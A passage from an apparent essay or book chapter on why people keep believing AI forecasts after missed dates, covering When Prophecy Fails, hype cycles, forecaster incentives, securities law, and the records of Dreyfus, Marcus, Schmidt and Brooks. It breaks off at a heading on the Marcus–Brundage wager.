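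*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this is largely false. The group had been recruiting for months. One follower, the physician Charles Laughead, sent announcements to publishers, and a magazine printed two of them, though *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently nobody published the first. On 18 December, three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

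The researchers had also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the crucial night he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Then he came back and announced that his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened "fantastically" when Riecken returned and started writing the message about the cancelled flood.

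Kelly's evidence about the recruiting is very strong because much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. The evidence that belief died quickly is more mixed. The group did break up, and Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. But Kelly also relies on Martin's later books, which never mention the prophecy, and people can stay silent about a belief because it embarrasses them. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted. Laughead told the same magazine, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted," suggesting that the rescue had happened in a way nobody could see.

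Martin and the Laugheads also went on believing in contact with aliens. Kelly reasonably doesn't count this as a survival of the prophecy, since the book's claim was about the flood. But something similar happened in AI, where people gave up Simon's forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years and still expected that machines would think. People can drop a dated claim and keep the general belief behind it without any special psychology, because they held the belief before the claim was made and had other reasons for it.

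Studies of other groups give little support to the idea that failure makes believers recruit harder. Kelly cites two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end of the world several times, and both found that recruiting suffered after a failed date. A Baha'i group studied by Balch and colleagues in 1983 lost members, conviction and enthusiasm. Hardyck and Braden (1962) studied Pentecostals who had expected a nuclear disaster. They came out of their shelters after 42 days with their faith intact, having decided that God had been testing them, but they did not try to convert anyone. Kelly's report that this study found neither lasting conviction nor recruiting is therefore too strong.

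In a 1985 review, J. Gordon Melton argued that believers seldom think a prophecy has failed, because the group decides that the event took place on a spiritual level. The best-known case is the Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ to return in October 1844. Most drifted away, but a minority concluded that the date was right and that Christ had begun a new task in heaven. Some of this minority founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than twenty million members. In a separate paper, Kelly objects that such reviews suffer from survivorship bias, because groups that lasted are much easier to study than those that vanished. Of Melton's five examples of survival, two groups had fallen apart immediately and a third had lost many members.

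AI researchers have behaved more like the Jehovah's Witnesses in these studies than like the group in Festinger's book. After the failures of the 1960s, few experts gave new dates for human-level machines, and after the expert-systems market collapsed, attendance at AI conferences fell for years. Recruiting picked up again when the machines improved. An AI forecaster can always redefine success, as Laughead did, but nobody can persuade a paying customer that failed software worked.

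### Is belief in AGI a conspiracy theory?

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), an article for MIT Technology Review, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He calls a machine smarter than people at everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". In his view, nobody can debunk AGI because its definition is flexible and its date keeps moving. He says believers think they have seen a truth that others miss, and expect AGI to bring salvation or disaster. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) quotes the anthropologist of religion Jeremy Cohen, whom Heaven interviewed and who finds "forms of magical thinking" in popular ideas of AGI. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told Heaven that AGI differs from computers and the internet because it "doesn't exist".

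Much of this is accurate. The definitions do conflict, forecasters have moved the dates for seventy years, and a company president who calls AGI a "spiritual concept" invites the comparison with religion. Vallor's point is weaker, because every invention was once something that did not exist, and the people who worked on flying machines in 1900 were not conspiracy theorists.

When AGI fails to appear by the predicted date, people who expected it usually say that it is late. Some, such as the AI Futures Project, openly change their estimates and give their reasons. They seldom reason like conspiracy theorists, who believe that a secret group is hiding the truth and treat a lack of evidence as proof of how well the group hides it.

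AI also makes measurable progress between one predicted date and the next. Anyone can check whether AI systems complete longer programming tasks than they did last year or prove theorems they couldn't prove before, whereas Martin's followers had no way to check on 19 December whether the saucers were closer than in November. Heaven's comparison would be much more convincing if these measures had stayed flat for ten years while believers kept announcing AGI, and it would have been more convincing in 1990 than when he made it.

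But progress on a measure doesn't guarantee that the goal will be reached, and it is little help in predicting when. Tesla's software improved for years while the company kept postponing the date for removing the driver. So the progress supports the general expectation of more capable machines better than it supports any forecaster's date, and it cannot settle what "AGI" should mean. Heaven is right that the word is vague, but he was wrong to conclude that the expectation has no connection with reality. That conclusion looks more wrong in late 2026 than it did in October 2025.

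### How people retell old failures

Everyone in a field with a long history of disappointment knows that history, including the people who have to raise money for the next attempt. Brown and Michael studied what people do with that knowledge. They call remembering how people once saw the future "retrospecting prospects", and using those memories to build a new future "prospecting retrospects". A promoter who retells an old failure can choose what to blame for it, and will do best to blame something that no longer applies, because the failure then becomes a reason to believe the new promise.

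In August 2020, Musk explained that Tesla's software had been trapped in a "local maximum", meaning that small changes could no longer improve its design, although a different design would do better. The old software had interpreted each camera's images separately, and Tesla was rewriting it to combine them across cameras and over time. This was a sensible account of the engineering, but it wrongly implied that the cause of the missed dates was gone. Drivers were still supervising their cars five years later.

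The researchers who took up the name AGI in the 2000s blamed AI's disappointments on the field's retreat into narrow problems. People who worked on neural networks blamed a shortage of computing power and data. That explanation proved largely right, because the networks improved enormously once researchers had much more of both.

These explanations all sound plausible at first, so listeners need a way to check them. A useful explanation identifies what was missing and predicts what will happen soon after someone supplies it. The explanation for neural networks' earlier failures passed this test in 2012, when a large network trained on a million labelled photographs beat every rival in an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Tesla's explanation passed only in part, because rewriting the software improved it but the cars still needed a driver.

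Brown and Michael also warn that people retell successes misleadingly, because they tend to credit the technology itself, forget how uncertain everything looked and adjust their old expectations to match the result. A funder who asked the leading experts of the early 1980s would have heard that neural networks had already failed, yet in 2026 it is easy to describe them as the obvious route to capable machines and the earlier failures as detours.

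## Why wrong forecasts cost their makers so little

Forecasters need a good excuse only if a miss would otherwise cost them something, and it often costs very little. Suppose a correct bold forecast earns 20 units of reputation, because people remember who saw the event coming, and a wrong one loses 1 unit, because most people forget it. If the chance of being right is p, announcing the forecast pays on average when:

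20p − (1 − p) > 0, so p > 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent

If a forecaster gains 20 units when a forecast is right and loses 1 when it is wrong, a forecast with a 10 per cent chance of being right has an expected gain of 1.1 units, even though it will probably fail. If the loss were 5 units, the forecast would need a 20 per cent chance to break even. If the loss were 20, it would need a 50 per cent chance.

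The numbers are invented, but people do seem to over-reward bold forecasts that come true. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) studied economists who made regular forecasts for the *Wall Street Journal*. Those who most often predicted extreme events correctly had worse records overall, because they predicted such events so often. Choosing forecasters by these successes would therefore have favored poor ones.

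A forecast also brings attention on the day it appears. If that attention is worth 1 unit and being wrong loses 1 unit, the forecaster at least breaks even with no chance of being right. The loss matters less when the forecast date is distant. For someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, losing 1 unit in twenty years matters only as much as losing 0.38 units today.

A wrong forecast hurts its maker more when the same audience comes back, as a weather forecaster's does, or when someone has kept the exact words. In the conference abstract *The rise and fall of promises*, Gaillard (2024) argues that scientists gain in the short term by overpromising, and that funders know this but carry on as before. Gaillard is building a search tool that finds dated predictions in large collections of text, so researchers can follow a promise over time and see whether anyone corrects it.

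### What forecasters do to look well informed

In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen modelled how people forecast when they care about their reputations, comparing two situations. In the first, a forecaster wants listeners to think he has good private information. Suppose everyone initially expects a certain machine to be built in 2050, but his own evidence points to 2030, and he trusts the two estimates equally. His honest forecast is 2040.

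A forecaster expects the machine in about 2040, while the common estimate is 2050. If he announces 2040, listeners who expect honesty will assume he settled halfway between his evidence and the common estimate, and conclude that his evidence pointed to 2030. He expects that evidence to look wrong by ten years. He would rather they thought it had pointed to 2040, and he can make them think so by announcing 2045.

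Once listeners understand this, they stop taking exact dates at face value. In the model, forecasters then make only rough statements, such as "sooner than most people think", which are unbiased but imprecise. So forecasters may be vague because nobody would believe a precise date from them, even if they aren't trying to escape blame.

The second situation is a contest in which only the most accurate forecaster wins. Suppose a hundred people guess 2050, which has a 60 per cent chance of being the closest guess, and would split a prize of 100 units if they won. Each can expect 0.6 units. Someone who alone guesses 2030, with a 10 per cent chance, can expect 10. Forecasters in a contest therefore have a reason to differ from one another, while those who want a reputation for being well informed have a reason to move towards the common view.

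Publicity seems to work more like a contest. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum (1999) found that American economic forecasters at independent firms, which gain most from publicity, strayed further from the average forecast than those at banks and industrial companies. But both models assume that the event happens and that everyone can see who was right. People don't agree on what would count as AGI, so reputation restrains AGI forecasters even less than it does forecasters in the models.

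### Who passes the promises on

Most people hear a forecast secondhand, and those who repeat it, like its maker, seldom face consequences when it is wrong. A newspaper that prints a striking predicted date gets readers that day, and if the date passes ten years later without the event, that is hardly news. Tetlock found that the experts the media sought out most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

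Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, have payoffs much like those in the first calculation. A fund that puts equal sums into twenty companies and loses everything on nineteen still triples its money if the last one returns sixty times its stake, so it has good reason to prefer a founder with a small chance of enormous success. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) writes in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that these investors explicitly encourage founders to overpromise.

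Governments repeat promises when officials worry about falling behind a rival. An official who funds a disappointing programme can say that other countries did the same, but an official who ignores a technology that a rival then masters has no such defence. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres. President Trump endorsed the plan, and its backers justified it partly by the need to stay competitive.

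Consultancies also sell opinions about which promises to believe. In *The business of expectations*, Pollock and Williams (2010) call such firms "promissory organisations" and study Gartner, the largest in information technology. According to the publicity for their later book, *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, Gartner leads a $6 billion industry of several hundred firms.

One of the two researchers watched a Gartner analyst review his own old predictions before a conference audience of more than 200. In 1996 the analyst had forecast that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80 per cent of campuses by 2001. He asked who thought this had happened, and very few people raised their hands. A few more did when he asked who had courses taught partly online. The audience laughed at his forecast that Western Governors University, a new online institution, would have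 a dramatic impact. He replied that it had at least made other universities think about technology.

Pollock and Williams conclude that getting this sort of provocative forecast wrong seems to matter little. The scene supports their conclusion, but people who had lost faith in the analyst were unlikely to attend his annual talk. The laughter was also premature, since Western Governors University now has well over 100,000 students.

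Gartner takes more care when a named company stands to lose business. Its Magic Quadrant ranks software sellers by "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute", and sellers who dislike their position complain. An analyst said as many as 16 or 17 colleagues might review a large and controversial report before publication.

A mistake by Gartner can hurt someone else more than it hurts Gartner. An English council asked the firm about a little-known software seller. Gartner's analysts had never heard of it and advised against its proposal. Another analyst later met the seller, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into Gartner's earlier ignorance. The council soon dropped the seller anyway.

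### Gartner's hype cycle chart

Gartner's best-known product is the hype cycle chart, the curve that Joly criticised for making disappointment look natural. The analyst Jackie Fenn introduced it in 1995. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of Pollock and Williams's *After Hype*, explains that she first meant it to warn buyers. Gartner later also used it to advise them on when to buy. The company sorts customers into aggressive, moderate and conservative types, and suggests that some can get ahead of their rivals by buying during the "trough of disillusionment", when others have lost interest.

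Gartner's chart fits few technologies, though the company calls it "an objective map". The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth go through excitement, disappointment and then wide adoption. Many spread without a dramatic boom and bust, and about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. The same height also means different things at each end of the chart, because the left side mostly shows enthusiasm rising and falling, while the right side shows a product slowly getting better.

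Arie Rip calls the hype cycle a folk theory, meaning that people accept it because it is familiar, not because anyone has tested it systematically. Pollock and Williams object that this overlooks the work behind such tools, and their chapter describes analysts arguing over where each technology belongs on the curve. Their objection rightly credits the analysts' work, but that work doesn't show that technologies follow the curve.

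In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a talk for clients, the speaker puts generative AI past the peak and in the trough. That may describe the mood of customers whose projects disappointed them, but it didn't help predict whether the models would improve, and they improved quickly.

Analysts can make exaggeration riskier. According to *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, they ask start-ups for paying customers and evidence of results, then check at later meetings whether the evidence has grown. One start-up named a large company as a partner, and an analyst told it that nobody there had heard of the start-up. But Pollock and Williams found no substantial evidence that such checks restrain famous founders with grand visions. Analysts also can't check forecasts about AGI by calling its customers, as they can with software companies, because it has none.

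### Acting on a claim without fully believing it

Investors cannot calculate the chance that a company will build AGI as they might the chance of a house fire. The sociologist Jens Beckert (2016) argues that people in this position imagine how the future might go and act as if it will go that way. He calls these imagined futures "fictional expectations" because nobody can yet know whether they are true, not because they are false. Unlike a novel's readers, investors have to find the story credible enough to risk money on. Such a story is rarely based on a calculation, so if it fails, investors usually can't point to one that the forecaster got wrong.

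Investors can also profit from a forecast they doubt. Kean Birch (2023), who studied venture capital, uses "reflexive expectations" for cases in which people act on a claim because they expect others to act on it. Suppose an investor gives a start-up a 2 per cent chance of building AGI, but a 60 per cent chance of attracting a buyer who will pay three times as much for its shares next year. Even if the shares are otherwise worthless, the investor can expect to get back 0.6 × 3, or 1.8 times the stake. A missed date then hurts only those who still hold shares when others lose confidence.

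The people who most need to check a promise may be the least inclined to doubt it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough". The engineers who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how much judgement went into them. Outsiders who opposed the missiles or preferred bombers also had doubts. Doubt was lowest among the people in between, who were committed to the missiles and used the figures but had not produced them.

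MacKenzie sketched his curve rather than measuring it, and it fits AI only in part. The British specialists Galanos interviewed worried that other people expected too much, as MacKenzie's account would suggest. But by 2026, researchers inside AI companies expected automated research sooner than many outside forecasters did, and the outsiders then moved towards the researchers' view. People close to the work know its weaknesses, but they also see new results first.

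### What the law punishes

Investors can sometimes win damages from a forecaster in court, but American securities law protects most forecasts. Under the main anti-fraud rule, investors have to show that a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important. Courts dismiss vague optimism as "puffery", meaning talk that no reasonable investor would rely on.

In 1995 Congress added a further protection, a "safe harbour" that limits companies' liability for forward-looking statements in private lawsuits. A company is normally protected if it identifies a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without such warnings, it is normally protected if investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

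| Kind of statement | Invented example | Usual treatment in a private securities suit |
|---|---|---|
| Vague optimism | "Our future in autonomy is incredible" | Puffery, so no liability |
| Forecast with meaningful warnings | "We expect driverless cars next year" | Safe harbour |
| The same forecast in an initial public offering | "We expect driverless cars next year" | No statutory safe harbour |
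| Claim about the present | "This car has driven 1,000 miles unsupervised" | Ordinary fraud rules |

Elon Musk, for example, has missed a long series of dates he predicted for self-driving cars. In 2024 Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in California, dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders who said that he and the company had exaggerated the technology's safety and progress. She held that the law protected statements about Tesla's future plans, and that the shareholders had not adequately supported their claims about the other statements.

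Tesla's customers have had more success than its shareholders by suing over statements about the present. In May 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed owners to sue over Tesla's statements that their cars already had the hardware for full self-driving. In August 2025, she let California buyers bring that claim as a group. Neither ruling decided whether Tesla had deceived anyone. The customers also sued under different laws from the shareholders, so the wording of Tesla's statements was not the only reason for the different results.

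In August 2018, Musk wrote that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured", which was also a claim about the present rather than a forecast. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, sued him, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. A court can test a claim this specific, but investors who sue over one may still lose, as Tesla shareholders did in 2023 when a jury cleared Musk over the same message.

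The safe harbour does not cover an initial public offering, in which a company first sells shares to the public. Such a company has no history of public forecasts for buyers to judge it by, and its managers know far more about it than buyers do. Buyers can also sue over an important false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The forecasts in Anthropic's 2026 filing to list shares therefore had less protection than Musk's remarks to Tesla's shareholders. Courts can still dismiss claims based on puffery in these cases, and they give weight to specific warnings.

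The safe harbour also does not cover companies that do not yet file public reports. These companies usually raise money from professional investors and can warn them directly. OpenAI advised its investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", partly because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Few lawyers could fault this warning, which also makes an enormous promise about how much AGI could change.

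### Company essays about AGI

A chief executive who writes about the future of humanity on a personal website usually makes few claims that an investor could sue over. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two such essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's much longer *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds the same four moves in both. Each writer distances himself from hype and then makes sweeping predictions. He presents AI as the next step in history, although companies and investors are choosing to build it. He admits risks but doesn't let them change his conclusion. He also describes a future that requires companies like his without discussing their commercial interests.

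Amodei's essay clearly shows the first move. He objects to AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then predicts a doubled human lifespan and cures for most cancers. Barkett notes that two rivals with different styles wrote very similar essays and, without calling this bad faith, argues that their companies' position pushes them towards this kind of writing.

Barkett is less convincing about Amodei's caveats. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including slow experiments and missing data. He uses them to explain why he expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress to take five to ten years rather than happen all at once. The limits affect his estimate, even if a reader thinks it is far too high.

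Two essays also cannot show that the companies' position caused the similarity. Good had no AI company when he opened his 1965 paper by writing that "the survival of man" depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. People who expect such a machine may write this way whoever employs them. Barkett would need to compare the executives' essays with those of equally optimistic people who have nothing to sell to separate the two explanations. The study also has no evidence about whether the essays persuaded anyone, as Barkett acknowledges.

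Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI "deep hype", a promise so large and so far away that nobody can check it now. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but in his account deep hype can attract money for decades. He argues that shifting dates let promoters avoid being held to account in the short term.

This describes Simon's "visible future" well, but it doesn't fit all of his examples. He quotes Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of an even chance of AGI by 2028, Amodei's remark in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026, and Demis Hassabis's date of 2030. These are different people disagreeing rather than one person moving a date, and all three dates are close enough to check. Altman's "few thousand days" is vaguer, since 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is nearly fourteen.

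Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, then treats statements about it as fictions. Readers who doubt that assumption have little reason to accept his conclusion. AI has measurably improved, so his complaint that deep hype often delivers no "tangible progress" fails, as does Heaven's comparison with conspiracy theories. His point about incentives still holds, because a company can profit from an unverifiable promise even if the promise later comes true.

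### Why alarm attracts attention too

Frightening forecasts can be as rewarding as hopeful ones. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2023) asks why pessimistic stories about AI have "performed so well". To answer this, Audétat draws on media studies and the sociology of expectations, and connects a technology's popularity with how people direct and fund research. Belsunces Gonçalves similarly argues that warnings of extinction make AI look powerful and present its developers as humanity's guardians.

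An experiment on news headlines gives Audétat's view some support. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 100,000 versions of headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by about 2.3 per cent. The effect is small and concerns news in general, so it cannot show that fear of AI attracts more money than hope does.

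The incentives are also different for the most extreme warnings, because nobody would be left to credit a correct prediction of human extinction. Anyone who gives such a warning must want attention now, or hope that people will act in time to prevent extinction. Warnings can also harm a company, because regulators can cite them as a reason to restrict it and opponents can quote them in court.

### Forecasters who pay for what they say

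Many people who make bold claims about AI risk or give up money or jobs to do so. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Some optimists have also put their careers and savings into developing the machines they predict.

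Such people almost certainly believe what they say, which counts against the idea that AI forecasts are mostly salesmanship. But their sincerity doesn't make the forecasts accurate. Charles Laughead, for example, lost his job at a Michigan college over his belief in a predicted flood that never came.

Incentives can also lead the public to hear mostly bold claims even when every forecaster is sincere. AI Impacts argued that optimists are more likely to enter the field and to publish their dates. Investors then favour the most confident of them. A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. Company leaders had plenty of reason to promise too much, yet their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out to be only slightly early.

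## How predictions that AI will fail survive their own failures

Many people who doubt AI have predicted that machines would not do some task, or would not do it for decades, and then seen a machine do it. Like the optimists, they have ways to keep their general view after a particular prediction fails.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of the field, that whenever a program played good checkers or solved a new kind of problem, critics replied that this was not thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. By that definition no machine can be intelligent, so predictions that AI will fail can't be wrong.

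The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues named AI feats that would alarm them, such as solving a Millennium Prize problem, a famous question in mathematics with a $1 million reward. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game", in which people deny that they ever doubted AI could achieve its latest feat and name another that would convince them.

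It is reasonable to drop a test if passing it turns out to require less than everyone had thought, though some people drop a test only because a machine has passed it. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw thought that a successful chess machine would get to the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. This showed that a machine could play chess well without general intelligence, so people had good reason to stop treating chess as a test of it.

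Asking what else the machine can do helps to tell the two apart. People valued chess as a test because they expected a machine that played it well to have other abilities too, but Deep Blue didn't have them. The chatbots that can hold a long conversation can also translate, write programs and prove theorems, so it is harder to justify now calling conversation trivial. If one feat after another turns out to need less intelligence than people thought, a sceptic should expect the next one to need less too, and to come sooner.

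### Dreyfus and the chess program

In December 1965 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, released *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He argued that AI researchers, like alchemists, had mistaken a few early successes for progress towards their goal. One of his examples was chess, where Simon and Newell's program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. With two years left before their deadline, Dreyfus wrote, "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

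In 1967 Seymour Papert of MIT arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. SIGART's newsletter announced that the machine could beat Dreyfus, who had said a ten-year-old could beat it.

Dreyfus's critics said his loss to Mac Hack refuted his forecast that computers could never play decent chess. Dreyfus answered that he had only described the programs of 1965, and his sentence did use the present tense, "can play". But he had used it in an argument that people play chess in a way digital computers could not copy, so readers had good reason to think he expected the weakness to last. His loss was evidence against that expectation, but he was not a good player, and Mac Hack's games against rated tournament players the same year were stronger evidence. If he had said how well a program would play by 1970, nobody would have had to argue about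 what he meant.

Dreyfus thought that a good chess player first notices the part of the board that matters ("zeroing in") and only then works through possible moves ("counting out"). He argued that programs could only count out, and that the number of possibilities quickly grew too large to search, an objection Lighthill also made eight years later. Dreyfus added that people understand ambiguous sentences from a sense of context that they could never write down as rules.

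Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of early AI programs has lasted much better than his claims about what computers could do. He doubted that hand-written rules could capture ordinary language, and after programmers had spent decades writing them, the systems that finally handled it learned from examples instead. But he was wrong about chess, where checking possible moves very quickly was enough to beat the champion. He also blamed the digital computer itself, because it works in separate, exact steps, and later argued that intelligence needs a human-like body. Language models run on digital computers without a body and cope well with ambiguity.

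### What "hitting a wall" meant

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is probably the best-known critic of today's AI. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 10 March 2022) opens with Hinton's failed advice about radiologists. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. The title leaves unclear what would stop improving, or when, and people can read it in at least three ways.

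| What "hitting a wall" could mean | How the claim stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deep learning will soon stop improving | Wrong |
| Training larger networks on more text will bring shrinking gains | Disputed |
| Larger networks alone will not reach AGI | Open, and dependent on the definition of AGI |

Marcus has since defended the narrower readings. In Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, he calls the essay a critique of "pure pretraining scaling", which means relying on ever more text and computing power. In an interview with Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, he says the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. Two years after the essay, in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns".

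Those readings have some support. AI companies did add other methods, such as training models to reason step by step. Marcus has long wanted researchers to combine neural networks with rule-based software, and many systems that prove theorems do this by using Lean, a language in which ordinary software can check each step of a proof. But Todd counts pretraining among four sources of progress that have all kept working. And few people who read in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall would have expected the next four years to be its most successful.

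Mind Matters quotes a fairer point that Marcus made in December 2024. When a critic publishes a question that a model gets wrong, the question may end up in the next model's training text, so a correct answer from that model doesn't show that it has overcome the general weakness. Researchers can test for the weakness with new questions of the same kind. Marcus said that none of the weaknesses he had listed in 2020, which included mathematical reasoning, had been "remotely robustly solved", but he didn't say what score would count as robust.

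### "Pure fantasy"

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress in AI mathematics. Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but does not quote the forecast itself. Schmidt made the argument more than once, most clearly in a podcast of 17 July, which The Singju Post's *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like* (2025) transcribes. There he thought it "likely" that AI-based "world class mathematicians" would emerge "in the next one year".

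The timing was bold because, that same month, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that few mathematicians had expected this, but that the result did not show the models could do research, because Olympiad problems have known answers.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Fortune (2026), and in July AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers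 are spread out. At dinner the night before, someone had asked Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

Schmidt's forecast was also vague, because he gave no test for a "world class" mathematician. If the phrase means a system that can solve problems that had defeated the best people, his forecast came true about two months before his deadline. If the system must also choose good questions and build new theories without help, his deadline was too early, and the forecast may still be unmet. Marcus's phrase "pure fantasy" is just as vague, but it suggests that nothing close to the forecast would happen. He made the larger mistake, since the two most famous results came within about four months of Schmidt's date. Many AI researchers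 were also too pessimistic. The median researcher in a December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a problem of that kind until about 2054.

Other doubts about AI mathematics did not last long. On 28 July the mathematician Urs Schreiber wrote in *Math in the Age of AI* that AI was solving conjectures he had never heard of, while "the deep structural problems remain open". In August the security expert Bruce Schneier was more careful in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier, 2026), sorting the results so far into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. He also mentioned that Anthropic had published an attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of the hypothesis followed three months later.

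Some objections were sound. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett) reported that OpenAI's proof qualified for the prize only through "a controversial loophole". The proof relied on an outside force acting on the fluid, which many mathematicians considered a less interesting case. That is a good reason to be less impressed that it passed the test. The objection stopped applying on 20 November, when Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that needed no outside force. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that mathematicians had learned little from OpenAI's solution. This matters to mathematicians, but a proof does not have to be enlightening to qualify for the prize.

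### What Marcus would accept as AGI

Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but he argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that it does not mean AGI has arrived, because Alpöge had to guide the models for months. He may be right that AGI hasn't arrived, but the need for guidance is a weak reason to think so, since doctoral students also need guidance to prove hard theorems and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

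Marcus raised a better doubt in October, after OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results. He wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system might be a step towards AGI, or might work only where software can check the answers. Schmidt had used much the same fact to support his forecast. He expected AI to master mathematics and programming early because a machine can practise them endlessly without data from the outside world. Both men can be right, because other fields may lack the feature that made mathematics easier for AI.

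In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus defines AGI as a flexible, general intelligence that is at least about as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. He says that Goertzel and Legg, who helped to coin the term, approved this definition, and that other people have moved their goalposts but he has not. The definition has stayed the same, but it doesn't specify which people to compare the machine with, or how reliable it must be at which tasks, so Marcus can decide later whether a machine meets it. He was more precise when he offered Elon Musk a bet, for which Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) listed tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs.

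### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks complained that nobody can refute claims about magical future machines, and he tried to make his own claims refutable. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he would be 95. He marked each one "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime".

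In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. In mid-2026 he retired his long tables of predictions. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he scored seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 before their dates had passed, which left 19 open. His doubts about robots look sound. He had said that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and he has yet to see one do even one such task dependably.

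He graded two of his other predictions too generously. He had predicted that before 2032 no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not mark the prediction wrong, because people at Waymo advise the cars remotely when they get stuck. Instead he created a category, "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have happened but differ from what companies had promised. The remote staff are a real difference, but he added the category only after the event.

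Brooks had also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts this prediction as correct because of large language models. But language models are a form of deep learning, and he explains in the same scorecard that engineers build them from deep learning networks. Brooks therefore read "driverless" strictly and "beyond deep learning" loosely, and both readings improved his score. Readers can see this only because he left his original wording in place, which few forecasters on either side have done.

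A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2027" also leaves a lot of room for error, because it is still correct if the event comes in 2060 or never. Brooks said that electric cars would not make up 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027. The share was below 8.5 per cent in 2025, so he counts the prediction as accurate, though he calls it "probably wildly optimistic".

### The Marcus–Brundage wager

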